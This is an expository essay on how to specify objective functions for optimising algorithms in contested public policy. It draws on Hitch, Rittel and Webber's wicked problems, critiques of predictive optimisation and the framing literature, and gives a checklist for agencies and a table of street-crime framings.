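# Specifying the objective an algorithm should optimise when policy goals are contested

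## What an optimising algorithm needs and why policy problems fail to supply it

An optimising algorithm searches a set of possible decisions and returns the one with the best score. Public bodies use such algorithms, or consider using them, to decide who gets subsidised housing, when schools start in the morning and which patient receives a donated organ. Somebody has to define "best" beforehand as a formula, and in public policy people often disagree about what the formula should reward. They may also disagree about what the problem is or what causes it. Military analysts and city planners encountered these difficulties in the 1950s and 1960s, and much of the vocabulary for discussing them dates from then.

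Suppose ten people have applied to a council for three supported flats. The variable x₁ is 1 if the first applicant gets a flat and 0 if not, and x₂ to x₁₀ are defined the same way for the other applicants. A decision is then a row of ten ones and zeros. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rows make up the decision space, the set of all decisions the algorithm may consider.

A constraint is a condition that every acceptable decision must meet, whatever its score. "Fill all three flats, with one person in each" is a constraint, and it cuts the 1,024 rows to 120. If four of the ten applicants use wheelchairs and the council also requires at least one flat to go to a wheelchair user, the 20 rows that include no wheelchair user are ruled out and 100 remain.

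The objective function is the formula that scores each possible decision, and the algorithm looks for the decision with the highest or lowest score. In the simplest version, every applicant i has a number sᵢ, and a decision's score is the sum s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀x₁₀. The algorithm returns the row with the highest sum among the 100. A clerk could do this by hand, and although a city with thousands of applicants needs a computer, the logic is the same.

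Who gets the flats then depends on what sᵢ stands for. If it is the number of months on the waiting list, the flats go to the people who have waited longest, as far as the wheelchair rule allows. If it is a nurse's rating of how dangerous another winter outdoors would be for each person, they may go to three different people. The search is correct in both cases, and no amount of computing will show which number the council should have used.

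### The search for public goals in the 1960s

Analysts in operations research, the use of mathematics to recommend decisions, faced the problem of choosing an objective by the early 1950s. Charles Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) observed that analysts usually "solved" the problem by taking the first plausible objective that came to mind. If they thought of several, they tried them all and compromised among the results. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) called the choice of objective the central problem of the discipline. In his experience, it affected a study's results far more than the choice of mathematical model, which got most of the debate. He complained that some analysts fell back on "mechanitis", one of the fallacies in the Koopman address he was commenting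 on. They had the machine optimise for each criterion in turn and then took something like a majority vote.

Hitch's best example comes from anti-submarine warfare. Suppose a navy scores its escort formations by the probability that they stop enemy submarines from getting through the screen. The navy can then score very well by keeping all its ships in harbour. If the analyst adds a constraint to rule that out, extremely dense screens score best. Dense screens mean few screens, so perhaps too little shipping crosses the Atlantic, and the analyst adds another constraint. The escorts existed to keep war shipping moving, which the formula did not measure. Hitch advised distrusting any criterion that needs repeated constraints like these to avoid absurd results.

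Hitch thought the field lacked a theory of good objectives because it was young, and he expected one to emerge after some bad theories. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, Hitch (1960) went further and urged analysts to examine high-level objectives as well as low-level ones, arguing that means and ends do not differ in kind.

Politicians were looking for goals too. In *Memorandum Concerning the Commission on National Goals*, Eisenhower (1960) restated that "We must first define these tasks" and then understand how to accomplish them. The commission's report, *Goals for Americans*, came out in paperback that December, and a six-part television series based on it, *National Goals*, followed in 1961. The series is now in the Indiana University Libraries Moving Image Archive.

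The most ambitious attempt was programme budgeting, or the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System. The Pentagon adopted a version in 1961, and in August 1965 President Johnson ordered it for the whole federal government. Held (1966) wrote in *PPBS comes to Washington* that every department had to define clearly the major objectives it chose to pursue and then analyse the alternative ways of reaching them. The flats example follows the same sequence of stating the objective, listing the options and comparing them. The instructions of October 1965 gave agencies until the following February to finish a structure of programmes and objectives, according to *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a history by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The government dropped the system in 1971.

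The reform might have failed even if everyone had agreed on the goals, so its failure is weaker evidence about contested goals than it seems. GAO did report that the executive branch and Congress had never agreed on what performance should be or how to measure it, and some agencies warned that no analysis could settle a choice such as the one between health and education. But the civilian agencies had less than six months to prepare, compared with over ten years for the Pentagon, and the new system ran alongside the ordinary budget without connecting to it.

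In *Looking Back at PPBS*, Havens (1977) drew on ten years in the federal budget office and wrote that few people there had believed a computer would work out the best distribution of funds. They knew that in many cases people did not agree even on which elements of a programme were costs and which were benefits. This is a serious problem for an objective function, because it leaves unclear whether a term should be added or subtracted. Havens also defended the legacy of PPBS, arguing that explicit analysis of costs, benefits and later-year effects became a routine part of budgeting once people stopped treating it as something special.

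### Rittel and Webber's ten properties

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at the University of California, Berkeley, looked back on the goals commissions, programme budgeting and Hitch's plea that analysts examine objectives "as critically and as professionally as we look at our models". They concluded that finding goals was proving extraordinarily hard and asked why.

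Rittel and Webber argued that planners had borrowed the methods of science and engineering, which suit what they called tame problems, such as solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound or forcing checkmate in five moves. In a tame problem the goal is clear, and so is whether somebody has reached it. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no agreed test of success and no objectively correct answer. Rittel and Webber put nearly all public policy in this class, from the route of a freeway to the rate of a tax. They used "wicked" in the sense of a vicious circle or a malignant growth, without implying that anybody meant harm. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, each of which removes something an optimiser relies on.

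**A fixed formulation.** The first property of a wicked problem is that nobody can state it completely before starting to solve it. Rittel and Webber's example is poverty. Poverty partly means low income, but low income may come from a weak national or regional economy or from a lack of skills among workers. If the cause is a lack of skills, the statement of the problem has to cover the schools and identify where in the school system the fault lies. If the cause is poor physical or mental health, it has to cover the health services. Where people live, or a lack of political and social skills, may also be a cause.

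The cause an analyst settles on implies a remedy. If the problem is deficient mental health services, the solution is to improve them. If the deficiency comes from a lack of community centres, the solution is to provide centres, and if it comes from poor treatment inside the centres, the solution is to train the therapists better. An algorithm that divided an anti-poverty budget would need a different decision space and a different quantity to maximise for each diagnosis. The analyst therefore cannot follow Eisenhower's order of work, which puts tasks first and methods afterwards.

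Rittel made the same point with a thought experiment in his 1971 lecture *On the Planning Crisis*. A competent person locked in a room with a written description of a tame problem will eventually produce a solution. If the problem is whether a company should introduce a new product, the person will soon come out to ask questions. Nobody could have foreseen some of these questions. For example, nobody needs to know whether the third floor can bear the weight of five heavy machines until someone decides to buy them.

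Any wicked problem can count as a symptom of another one (the eighth property), so there is no natural level at which to tackle it. People can also explain it in several ways (the ninth), and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. For example, they may blame street crime on too few police or on too many.

**A complete list of options.** Social policy has no finite set of rules, as chess does, and nobody can prove that a list of possible measures is complete (the sixth property). An earlier essay, *Ends and Means in Planning*, had concluded from this that if a rational decision requires a list of every possible action, no decision is ever perfectly rational. In the flats example, the 1,024 rows are complete only because the council has already decided that the question is how to share three flats among ten people. The rows don't include renting a fourth flat or paying an applicant's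 sister to take him in.

**A stopping rule.** An optimiser stops when it can show that no permitted decision scores higher. A planner can always try to do better (the second property) and stops for reasons outside the problem, such as running out of time, money or patience. The optimiser's proof shows that a decision scores best under the council's formula, but it gives the council no reason to stop asking whether the formula is right.

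**A test of success.** Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false (the third property). Many people are entitled to judge them, their judgements differ with their interests and values, and none has the power to set a rule for who is right. There is also no date for a final assessment (the fourth property), because consequences keep arriving and later ones may outweigh the early benefits. A formula that scores outcomes after one year may rank two policies in the opposite order from one that scores them after ten.

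**Trials without lasting consequences.** A chess player can lose a game and start another, but a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then take it away, and the effects of an experimental curriculum follow the pupils into adult life (the fifth property of wicked problems). Experience from elsewhere helps less than it seems to, because each wicked problem is essentially unique (the seventh). A city building a subway may resemble San Francisco in most respects but differ in the commuting habits that decide whether the subway succeeds. Planners also answer for what their mistakes do to people, whereas scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails (the tenth).

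The ten properties apply more strongly to some policy problems than to others. "Every attempt counts" is plainly true of building a freeway. A council that fills three flats every month sees many outcomes in a few years and can learn from them, although each applicant still lives with one decision. Rittel and Webber attributed all ten properties to wicked problems in general, which later critics dispute.

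### The performance measure as the wicked part

Rittel and Webber wrote that an optimisation model needs three inputs: a definition of the solution space, a system of constraints, and a measure of performance (the objective function). The measure must depend on both the variables the planner controls and those that belong to the surroundings. They called supplying these inputs "the wicked part of the problem" and thought it very likely mattered more than the search that follows. The methods of operations research, they argued, start to work only "after the problem has already been tamed".

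Rittel had set this out in his lecture. Operations researchers define the solution space, the constraints and the measure of effectiveness, and then optimise. Before the last step, somebody has to answer the difficult questions of which solutions are conceivable, which are admissible and what makes one better than another. The last step is then a search for a well-defined optimum.

Rittel argued that every constraint is a decision, usually a decision to resign oneself to something, so the difficulty lies in the constraints as well as in the measure. In his example, a company that makes prefabricated building parts wants to move them by truck, and the lowest underpass in the area limits the combined height of truck and load. The limit looks like a physical fact, but the company could pay to raise the underpass, or lift the parts over it by helicopter, if taller parts were worth enough. The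 council's three flats are a constraint of this kind. An objective function at least looks like a judgement, so people argue about it. They can easily mistake a number such as three for a fact and never discuss the choice of budget behind it.

In their abstract, Rittel and Webber rejected talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first", which leaves room for an optimum relative to a stated formula and stated limits. They objected to presenting that relative optimum as the answer to the original problem. They also suggested that taming a wicked problem "prematurely" is morally objectionable, but gave no rule for telling when taming is premature.

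Hitch had made much the same diagnosis seventeen years earlier, but he expected a theory of good objectives to emerge and thought analysts already knew enough to tell good objectives from very bad ones. Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody had a theory "that can locate societal goodness", or one that could settle questions of equity among groups with different values. Both positions can be right. Everyone in the navy wanted the convoys to arrive, so everyone could see what was wrong with a formula that kept them in port. Analysts can use that kind of check to rule out objectives that no party would defend, but not to choose between waiting time and medical danger, each of which has sincere defenders.

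Rittel made an exception for the military, where a strong chain of command can impose a goal. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958) casts doubt on that exception. It described the Air Force objectives behind decisions on the B-36 bomber as multiple, rapidly changing and partly in conflict. A chain of command settles who decides, but it does not necessarily provide one consistent objective to maximise.

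### Contested goals, unclear causality and shifting framings

Rittel and Webber discussed several kinds of difficulty without clearly separating them. Separating three of them helps when writing an objective function, because each causes problems in a different part of the model and needs a different remedy.

Goals are contested when people want different things from the same decision. In the flats example, everyone may agree on how long each applicant has waited and how ill they are, and still disagree about who should come first. More data will not end that disagreement. Rittel and Webber attributed such disagreement to the variety of groups in a modern society, where "problem-solution for one is problem-generation for another". It directly affects the objective function, which must rank outcomes that people rank differently.

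Causality is unclear when people agree on what they want but do not know what would bring it about. Suppose the whole council wants people to spend as few nights on the street as possible. It then needs to know how many of those nights a flat would prevent for each applicant, and the number would be small for someone who would soon have found a room anyway. The formula "total nights prevented" is easy to write, but the numbers that go into it may be badly wrong. Experiments and better records can help, at least where decisions repeat.

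A framing is a description of a problem that determines what counts as its cause, its victims and its possible remedies. Framings shift when work on a solution changes that description. The council begins with a shortage of supported flats. Then someone notices that half the applicants came straight from hospital, and the problem becomes how hospitals discharge patients. When someone else proposes rent guarantees, the problem becomes why landlords turn these applicants away. Each shift changes the decision space and whose interests are at stake, so an algorithm that ranks ten applicants is no help once the council is negotiating with a hospital.

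A problem can have one of these troubles without the others. A transplant service might know a good deal about survival after surgery and still face a bitter dispute over whether it should maximise survival.

### Conflicts with the assumptions of machine learning

Rittel and Webber wrote about models that people built by hand. Machine learning adds another layer of optimisation. A program adjusts a model to minimise its error on past records, and the formula for that error, the loss function, is itself an objective function. An agency may then use the model's predictions to score applicants. In *Position*, a conference paper that calls for "planet-centred" AI to deal with problems such as climate change, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) restates the ten properties for machine learning. The usual procedure depends on developers being able to specify inputs, outputs, data and loss before they begin, contrary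 to the first property. No loss function has a minimum that identifies the correct policy. Records that developers set aside for testing cannot capture consequences that arrive decades later.

The paper then lists twelve conflicts between wicked systems and the assumptions of standard methods, and assigns each to a lack of agreement on values, a lack of knowledge, or both.

| Feature of the wicked system | What standard methods assume | Main source |
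|---|---|---|
| No stable objective function | Developers can fix the objective in advance | Values |
| Incompatible objectives, no global optimum | Fixed weights can express the trade-offs | Values |
| Changing environment | Patterns in the data hold steady or drift slowly | Knowledge |
| Path dependence and lock-in | Important effects fall within a limited period | Knowledge |
| Tipping points | Small errors have small effects | Knowledge |
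| Emergent behaviour | Success on the task predicts success in the whole system | Knowledge |
| Deep uncertainty | The system's structure is known and probabilities cover the rest | Knowledge |
| No safe way to explore | Mistakes during learning are cheap or reversible | Both |
| Open-ended change | The list of possible actions is fixed | Both |
| History is a poor guide | The future resembles the training data | Knowledge |
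| Feedback in the data | Data arise independently of the model's own influence | Knowledge |
| No definitive success metric | People agree on what success is | Both |

Anti-poaching patrols illustrate the entry on feedback. Conservation agencies use AI to detect poachers and plan rangers' routes. Pérez-Ortiz notes that better detection changes what poachers do. They may move elsewhere, become more sophisticated or turn more violent. The next season's records then show poaching that the patrols have already changed, so a model trained on them is partly learning the effects of its own use.

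Whether these conflicts arise does not depend on the subject area. Turning a wind farm's turbines to get the most energy is a sustainability problem, but it is a tame one because the objective is clear, the system has firm boundaries and the output is measurable.

The table is a conceptual argument and does not measure how much damage each conflict does in a given system. Pérez-Ortiz concedes that partial tools exist for many of the entries. Continual learning updates a model as conditions change, robust optimisation guards against bad cases, causal modelling deals with some kinds of feedback, and multi-objective methods handle several goals at once. Seven of the twelve conflicts come mainly from a lack of knowledge, and better data and methods can be expected to reduce these. In the conflicts over values, technical methods can only show what would be lost under each choice. Even with a perfect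 forecast of which applicants will fall ill without a flat, the council would still have to decide how much weight to give illness relative to years on the waiting list.

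## Deciding whether the goals are settled enough to optimise

An agency considering an optimiser can start by asking whether the people involved agree on what they want, and whether anyone knows how to bring it about. Hisschemöller and Hoppe's *Coping with intractable controversies* uses the answers to sort policy problems into a grid of four types. Hoppe's *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design* (2018) explains the grid by defining a problem as a gap between what is and what ought to be. People can vary in how certain they are about what is and how much they agree on what ought to be.

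| | People agree on the goal | People dispute the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Means well understood | Structured: keeping an airliner in the air | Ambivalent: ordering the queue for the first COVID-19 vaccines |
| Means uncertain | Uncertain: catching sepsis earlier in hospitals | Unstructured: deciding where to send police patrols |

Flight is the standard example of a structured problem. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, point out that everybody wants the plane to stay up and that engineers know how to keep it there.

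Everybody also wants patients to survive sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but software that warns of it has a mixed record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one warning system led to more treatment and that deaths fell after hospitals introduced another. A widely used model from the health-records company Epic missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

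When vaccine doses were scarce in the United States, the main difficulty in deciding who went first was settling the goal. Officials knew that age strongly predicted the risk of death, but they still had to rank health workers, who had put themselves in danger for months, against people with weak immune systems and against the workers who kept the economy running. As Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) note in *Against Predictive Optimization*, each group had a different kind of claim. Officials' knowledge was also incomplete, because nobody could forecast supply or take-up well.

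Police patrols have both difficulties. A force may aim to treat all crime equally, but Veale and colleagues show that this could mean either concentrating on high-crime areas to make the most arrests or giving a crime in a quiet area the same chance of a police response as one elsewhere. It is also unclear whether crime forecasts should guide preventive work in the community or faster responses to reported crimes.

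Many problems fall between the extremes, so John Alford and Brian Head proposed a graded classification in 2017. *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), summarises it. The classification sorts problems into nine types using two scales. The first is whether decision-makers understand both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. The second is whether the parties share knowledge and interests, have scattered knowledge but compatible interests, or differ in both.

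The category of scattered knowledge helps someone writing an objective function identify disputes that people can end by talking to each other. In the flats example, the hospital may know who is seriously ill and the shelter may know who has a sister with a spare room, but neither may have told the council. Pooling this knowledge could settle the order of the ten applicants without anyone changing their values.

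Alford and Head add that a problem is more likely to be wicked when very powerful parties can overwhelm weaker ones. Power also affects where a problem appears to belong in the grid. Hoppe and Turnbull argue in *The politicality of problem structuring* that a problem keeps its place only as long as a dominant group defines it that way, and that policymakers strongly tend to treat problems as structured. An agency that consults only its own staff will probably find agreement on the goal. Hoppe advises policy designers to treat every problem as unstructured at first and to spend a third to a half of their analysis and design time finding the right problem. The agency should also ask its critics to fill in the grid. If they put the problem in a different corner, the goal is probably less settled than the agency thinks.

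### Whether "wicked" is a useful diagnosis

The unstructured corner roughly matches Rittel and Webber's wicked problems. Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek (*A critical assessment of the wicked problem concept*, 2019) credit the idea with inspiring research in many fields, but say it has also caused confusion because scholars have defined and used it in so many ways.

Peters (2017), in *What Is so Wicked About Wicked Problems?*, called the concept a fad and argued that many problems labelled wicked do not meet a strict definition. Peters and Tarpey's survey of policy experts, *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019), supports this argument. The experts saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of wickedness. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how many wicked problems exist, but it does suggest that a problem with one or two of the attributes should not be assumed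 to have the rest. Peters and Tarpey still found the separate attributes useful for understanding a problem. An agency can check for those that would prevent its optimiser from working, such as an incomplete list of options, without deciding whether the whole problem is wicked.

Others object that wickedness is a matter of degree and can change. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept altogether and argue that the policy sciences already had better ones. They prefer to build on scholars such as Herbert Simon, who distinguished ill-structured from well-structured problems. Simon held that well-structured problems usually began as ill-structured ones, which professionals slowly made routine by breaking them down and adding constraints. If so, people make problems tame, and they may later find that a tame problem has become ill-structured again.

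Alford and Head's complaint is more practical. Officials who see a problem as one intractable whole do not know where to begin, and if they count only a transformation as success, they see every modest improvement as a failure. Noordegraaf, Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *Weaknesses of wickedness*, also criticise the theory, attributing its popularity to the way it connects uncertain, political issues with hopeful strategies for strengthening networks, trust and learning. Those strategies may well help, but a council with three empty flats must still decide which three people to house.

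*The wicked, wicked problems*, from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, dismisses the ten criteria for wicked problems as a hodgepodge of truisms, features of decision-making in general and confused points. It argues that the criteria rest on an outdated pessimism about social science, and that far fewer problems may be wicked than scholars often claim. This objection is good where the means are uncertain, but weaker where people dispute the goal. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examined the debates over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, in which scientific knowledge is central, and concluded that more information was unlikely to resolve such problems on its own.

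Defenders of the concept put more weight on its practical warning than on its strict definition. Head (2022), in *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems*, argues that governments should aim to manage these problems better rather than solve them directly, which is at least an answer to the charge that the concept excuses inaction. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* still treats wicked and tame as different types of difficulty, but locates the difference in how people perceive and respond to a problem, which is close to Turnbull and Hoppe's own position. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) describes a newer framework that replaces the label with two dimensions: the complexity of the system, and how far the parties diverge in values, knowledge and power. Dimensions like these are more useful to an agency considering an algorithm than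 the label "wicked" or "tame", because they show what kind of work remains.

Part of that work is asking a narrower question. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) discusses ten very broad problems, including how to align AI systems with human goals and how to deal with the economic disruption that AI causes. It considers whether calling these problems hard implies that they are wicked and unsolvable, and concludes that there is hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions" of them, which need not be wicked.

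The council could sharpen "Who should get the flats?" into "Which three tenancies would prevent the most nights on the street over the next year?" That question has a correct answer, though it may be hard to find. But whoever chose to count nights on the street rather than years on the waiting list has settled the dispute while appearing only to clarify it. Sharpening is reasonable when people who disagree about the wider problem agree that the narrower question is worth answering.

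### The case against predictive optimisation

Agencies often make a question more precise by turning it into a prediction. Wang and colleagues call a system "predictive optimization" if it uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. A college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades fits this definition. A fixed test-score threshold does not, nor does a model that imitates admissions officers' past decisions. Prediction appeals to policymakers because it seems to let them adopt whichever rule predicts best instead of arguing about what the rule should be.

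Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and selected eight with serious consequences. Wang and colleagues list what each system predicts:

- COMPAS: whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date
- the Allegheny Family Screening Tool: child maltreatment
- HireVue: job performance
- EAB Navigate: dropping out of education
- Upstart: creditworthiness
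- Facebook's system: suicide risk
- Optum's ImpactPro: medical risk
- Velogica: life insurance risk

They then checked every system for seven flaws, which follow the steps of building and using a model. First, an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring will not keep her. The model may also predict a recorded quantity, such as arrests, that differs from what the agency cares about, such as crimes.

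The records may come from the wrong population. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so the tool's risk thresholds lead to too much detention. Even with suitable records, people's futures are hard to predict. COMPAS could use 137 features of each defendant, but a formula using only two predicted nearly as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

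Errors also fall unevenly on different groups, and adjusting the model cannot fully prevent this. Suppose a score sorts defendants into a high band, where 60% reoffend, and a low band, where 20% do, and these rates hold in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people are in the high band, and 20 of the 60 who will not reoffend get a high score (33%). In the second group, 20 people are in the high band, and 8 of the 72 who will not reoffend get a high score (11%). Each score implies the same risk of reoffending in both groups, yet people who will not reoffend are three times as likely to get a high score if they are in the first group.

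People who receive a wrong decision need a way to challenge it, but explaining decisions and hearing appeals take up the staff time that the agency hoped to save. The Dutch cabinet resigned over a scandal in which a fraud-detection system wrongly identified 30,000 parents as fraudsters, many of whom had no recourse.

The remaining flaw is that people change their behaviour in response to a score. A proposal called Life Years from Transplant would have allocated kidneys according to how long a model expected patients to live afterwards. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, giving people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason for rejecting the proposal.

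Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system they examined. They conclude that predictive optimisation is illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show why a given system is acceptable, and they offer 27 questions to help with this. They expect a stronger justification for a system that imposes a burden such as detention, or that leaves people no alternative, than for one that picks who sees holiday advertisements.

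The evidence is uneven. "Partial" covers cases where researchers had found the flaw only in a closely related system, or where Wang and colleagues supplied the analysis themselves. All seven entries for Velogica are partial. Wang and colleagues blame the gaps on secretive companies and a lack of research, which is plausible, but missing information does not show that a system has a flaw. It is a better reason to make developers produce the evidence.

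One objection is that human decisions share many of these flaws. A judge who sets bail does not know what effect it will have on the defendant, predicts badly and may be unable to explain an intuition. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, but reply that developers sell predictive systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and that a system without those qualities has lost its justification. They add that people who write rules by hand can deliberate about several goals, whereas a predictive model has one target.

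This reply does not establish that the human alternative does less harm, and results vary between systems. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A non-randomised study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested weak effects or none. A presumption against prediction is reasonable, but good trial evidence should be able to overturn it.

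### What the optimiser would replace

Any such trial needs to compare the algorithm with the method it would realistically replace. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) argue that when an agency in US social policy has to choose whom to help anyway, an algorithm would mostly replace priority categories rather than the free judgement of caseworkers. To set these priorities, officials choose which attributes matter, turn continuous measures into categories (such as income below a threshold) and decide which categories come first.

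One of their two case studies was waiting lists for housing vouchers, which help poor households pay rent. Local housing authorities set the priorities. According to Liu and colleagues, Johnson and Zhang found a loose mix of values behind the priority categories, including traditional ideas about the deserving poor, a preference for people with local ties and a concern for health. The authorities had not formally specified any housing outcome the list was supposed to achieve.

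In McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, Johnson counts it as a benefit that categories leave room for several equally valid values. But she also notes that points systems often rank homelessness below age and disability, perhaps because advocates for elderly and disabled people have more political power. Johnson and Zhang's earlier paper, *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* (2019), described a "transparency paradox" in which anyone can see which groups have priority, but not why. Housing authorities tended to put veterans ahead of households that spent over 30% of their income on rent, although relieving high rents is arguably closer to the programme's purpose. Applicants also have to prove that they belong in a category, and some who qualify lack the time or know-how to do so.

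Zhang and Johnson's *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State* (2023), a larger study of 1,398 local voucher policies, found that many authorities avoided fine distinctions between applicants. Where they did set priorities, they often favoured people with formal ties to the local community. Simple queues also have problems. Some authorities remove applicants who do not answer letters, and the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Voucher Waitlist Management Practices Disadvantage Poorest Applicants* (2020) reports that this disadvantages poorer households because they are more likely to move while they wait.

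Johnson and Zhang think an algorithm might correct some of this. The authority would have to name an outcome, such as homelessness, and rank people by their risk of it. People with drug problems, whom stigma may have kept down the list, could then move up. By contrast, Wang and colleagues favour categories because of the vaccine queue, where the public could understand the priority groups, argue about the reasons for them and plan around them. Had the queue used a predictive ranking instead, people could have debated only the choice of outcome.

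The two sides disagree about whether a mixed list of categories reflects a real commitment to several values or the influence of whoever lobbied hardest. Both happen, and an authority can check its own list by asking for a public reason for each category. *A Baseline that Matters* proposes priority categories as the standard benchmark for social-policy algorithms. The comparison would at least show what happens to the same applicants under each method.

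The agency can also use a partial lottery, in which it sets a minimum standard and draws at random among those who meet it. A lottery suits decisions where nobody can predict who would benefit most, or where applicants have equally good claims. It also creates a fair comparison group, so the agency can later measure what its help achieved. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail, where equal treatment has a stricter meaning.

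Caseworkers with professional discretion can use facts that no form records. They may also be able to improve on an algorithm's assignments, according to Rambjer's (2025) study of how an employment service assigns jobseekers to programmes. An algorithm that ranks jobseekers by their risk of unemployment directs help to those in greatest need, but the programmes may do more for other people, so even perfect predictions may not produce the best assignment. The drawback of discretion is that two caseworkers may treat the same person differently.

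Increasing the supply of a scarce resource would reduce the need to rank people for it. In May 2018, 148,084 families were waiting for vouchers in New York City, according to *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing*. A better ranking changes which families get vouchers, but not how many. Liu and colleagues point out that adding resources may serve a policy's goals better than reallocating scarce ones, and that a predictive system itself uses staff and money.

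None of these alternatives avoids the dispute over goals. *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) uses waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to simulate different ways of allocating public housing. Some methods raised tenants' overall welfare more, while others housed more of the most disadvantaged applicants, so the best method depended on how much one valued redistribution.

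### Questions to ask before building a system

An agency can work through these questions in order:

1. Do people outside the agency, including its critics, describe the same problem? If their descriptions call for different remedies, the agency should not optimise yet, because it does not know what the options are.
2. When those people compare pairs of realistic cases, do they mostly agree on who should come first? If they do, the agency can try to write an objective for the whole decision. If they do not, it should optimise at most a part.
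3. Is there a part that every side would accept optimising, whatever they think of the rest? Once officials have settled the order of groups for a vaccine, for example, an algorithm can plan deliveries so that fewer doses spoil. If there is no such part, the agency should not optimise.
4. Is there evidence that acting on the score improves the outcome? If people agree on the goal but nobody has this evidence, the agency should run a trial first.
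5. Can people find out why they received a decision and get mistakes corrected, and is the system still worth having after the agency has paid for this? If not, the agency should not use it to make decisions about individuals.
6. Does the system do better than the existing categories, a simple points formula and a lottery, and would the same money achieve more as extra supply? A system that loses any of these comparisons is not worth building.

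Sepsis warnings pass the questions about goals, so the decision to use them then depends on trial results. Police patrols fail the questions at the start, at least until the force and the public agree on what the patrols are for. A housing authority would probably optimise only part of its decision. Its board could choose the priority categories and publish a reason for each. A predictive model could help define one of them, such as people at high risk of homelessness, a hybrid approach that Wang and colleagues suggest. If a category contained more people than there were vouchers, the authority could draw lots.

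## Setting out rival framings before choosing a measure

*Neighborhood, City, or Region* (Lowe, 2011) recounts how state agencies and advocates for homeless families in Massachusetts framed the same problem differently. The agencies saw housing as a scarce resource and wanted to repair the market, either by adding homes or by helping poor families pay for them, while the advocates saw housing as a legal entitlement. An algorithm built for the agencies might have housed as many families as the budget allowed. For the advocates, housing every entitled family was a constraint, so an algorithm could at most have looked for the cheapest way to meet it.

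The case for setting out rival framings first comes from *Frame Reflection* (1994), in which Donald Schön and Martin Rein studied policy disputes that facts alone do not settle. They defined frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation" (quoted in Braun, *Between representation and narration*). People use a frame to pick out a few features of a situation too complex to take in whole. Schön called the next step, from facts to recommendations, the "normative leap" (quoted on the website Laetus in Praesens).

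Entman (1993), in *Framing*, divides framing into four parts: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. In American news during the Cold War, for example, a foreign civil war was a problem, communist rebels were its cause, their aggression was wrong and the remedy was to support the other side. In an optimisation model, the problem definition suggests what to measure, the diagnosis suggests which variables matter, the judgement helps determine whether an outcome counts for or against a decision, and the remedy limits the decision space.

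Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another that had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, only 22% did. An agency that surveys residents about their priorities should therefore try more than one wording before putting the answers into a formula.

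One organisation can also hold two framings at once. Lowe examined a transport plan for the San Francisco Bay Area that treated congestion as a threat to the regional economy and proposed a rail expansion initially estimated to cost $10.5 billion. Elsewhere, the plan treated poor and minority residents' difficulty in reaching jobs and health care as a neighbourhood problem. A formula that minimises hours lost to congestion across the region could favour different projects from one that counts how many poor residents can reach a clinic within half an hour. Lowe chose the plan as an extreme case, but it shows why a modeller should look for rival framings within the agency as well as among its critics.

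### Five explanations of street crime

The table takes five of the explanations of street crime that Rittel and Webber listed and gives each an illustrative objective.

| Explanation | What the algorithm chooses | Objective | Likely recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few police | Where patrols go | Maximise the number of expected offences near a patrol | Concentrate patrols where records show most offences |
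| Too many police | Where patrols go | Minimise arrests for minor offences | Move patrols away from heavily policed streets |
| Too little opportunity | Who gets a training place | Maximise the number of young people in work after a year | Pay for apprenticeships |
| Too many guns | Where the city buys guns back | Maximise the number of guns handed in | Open buy-back desks near likely sellers |
| Inadequate laws | Which acts are crimes | Minimise the number of recorded crimes | Repeal the laws that people break most often |

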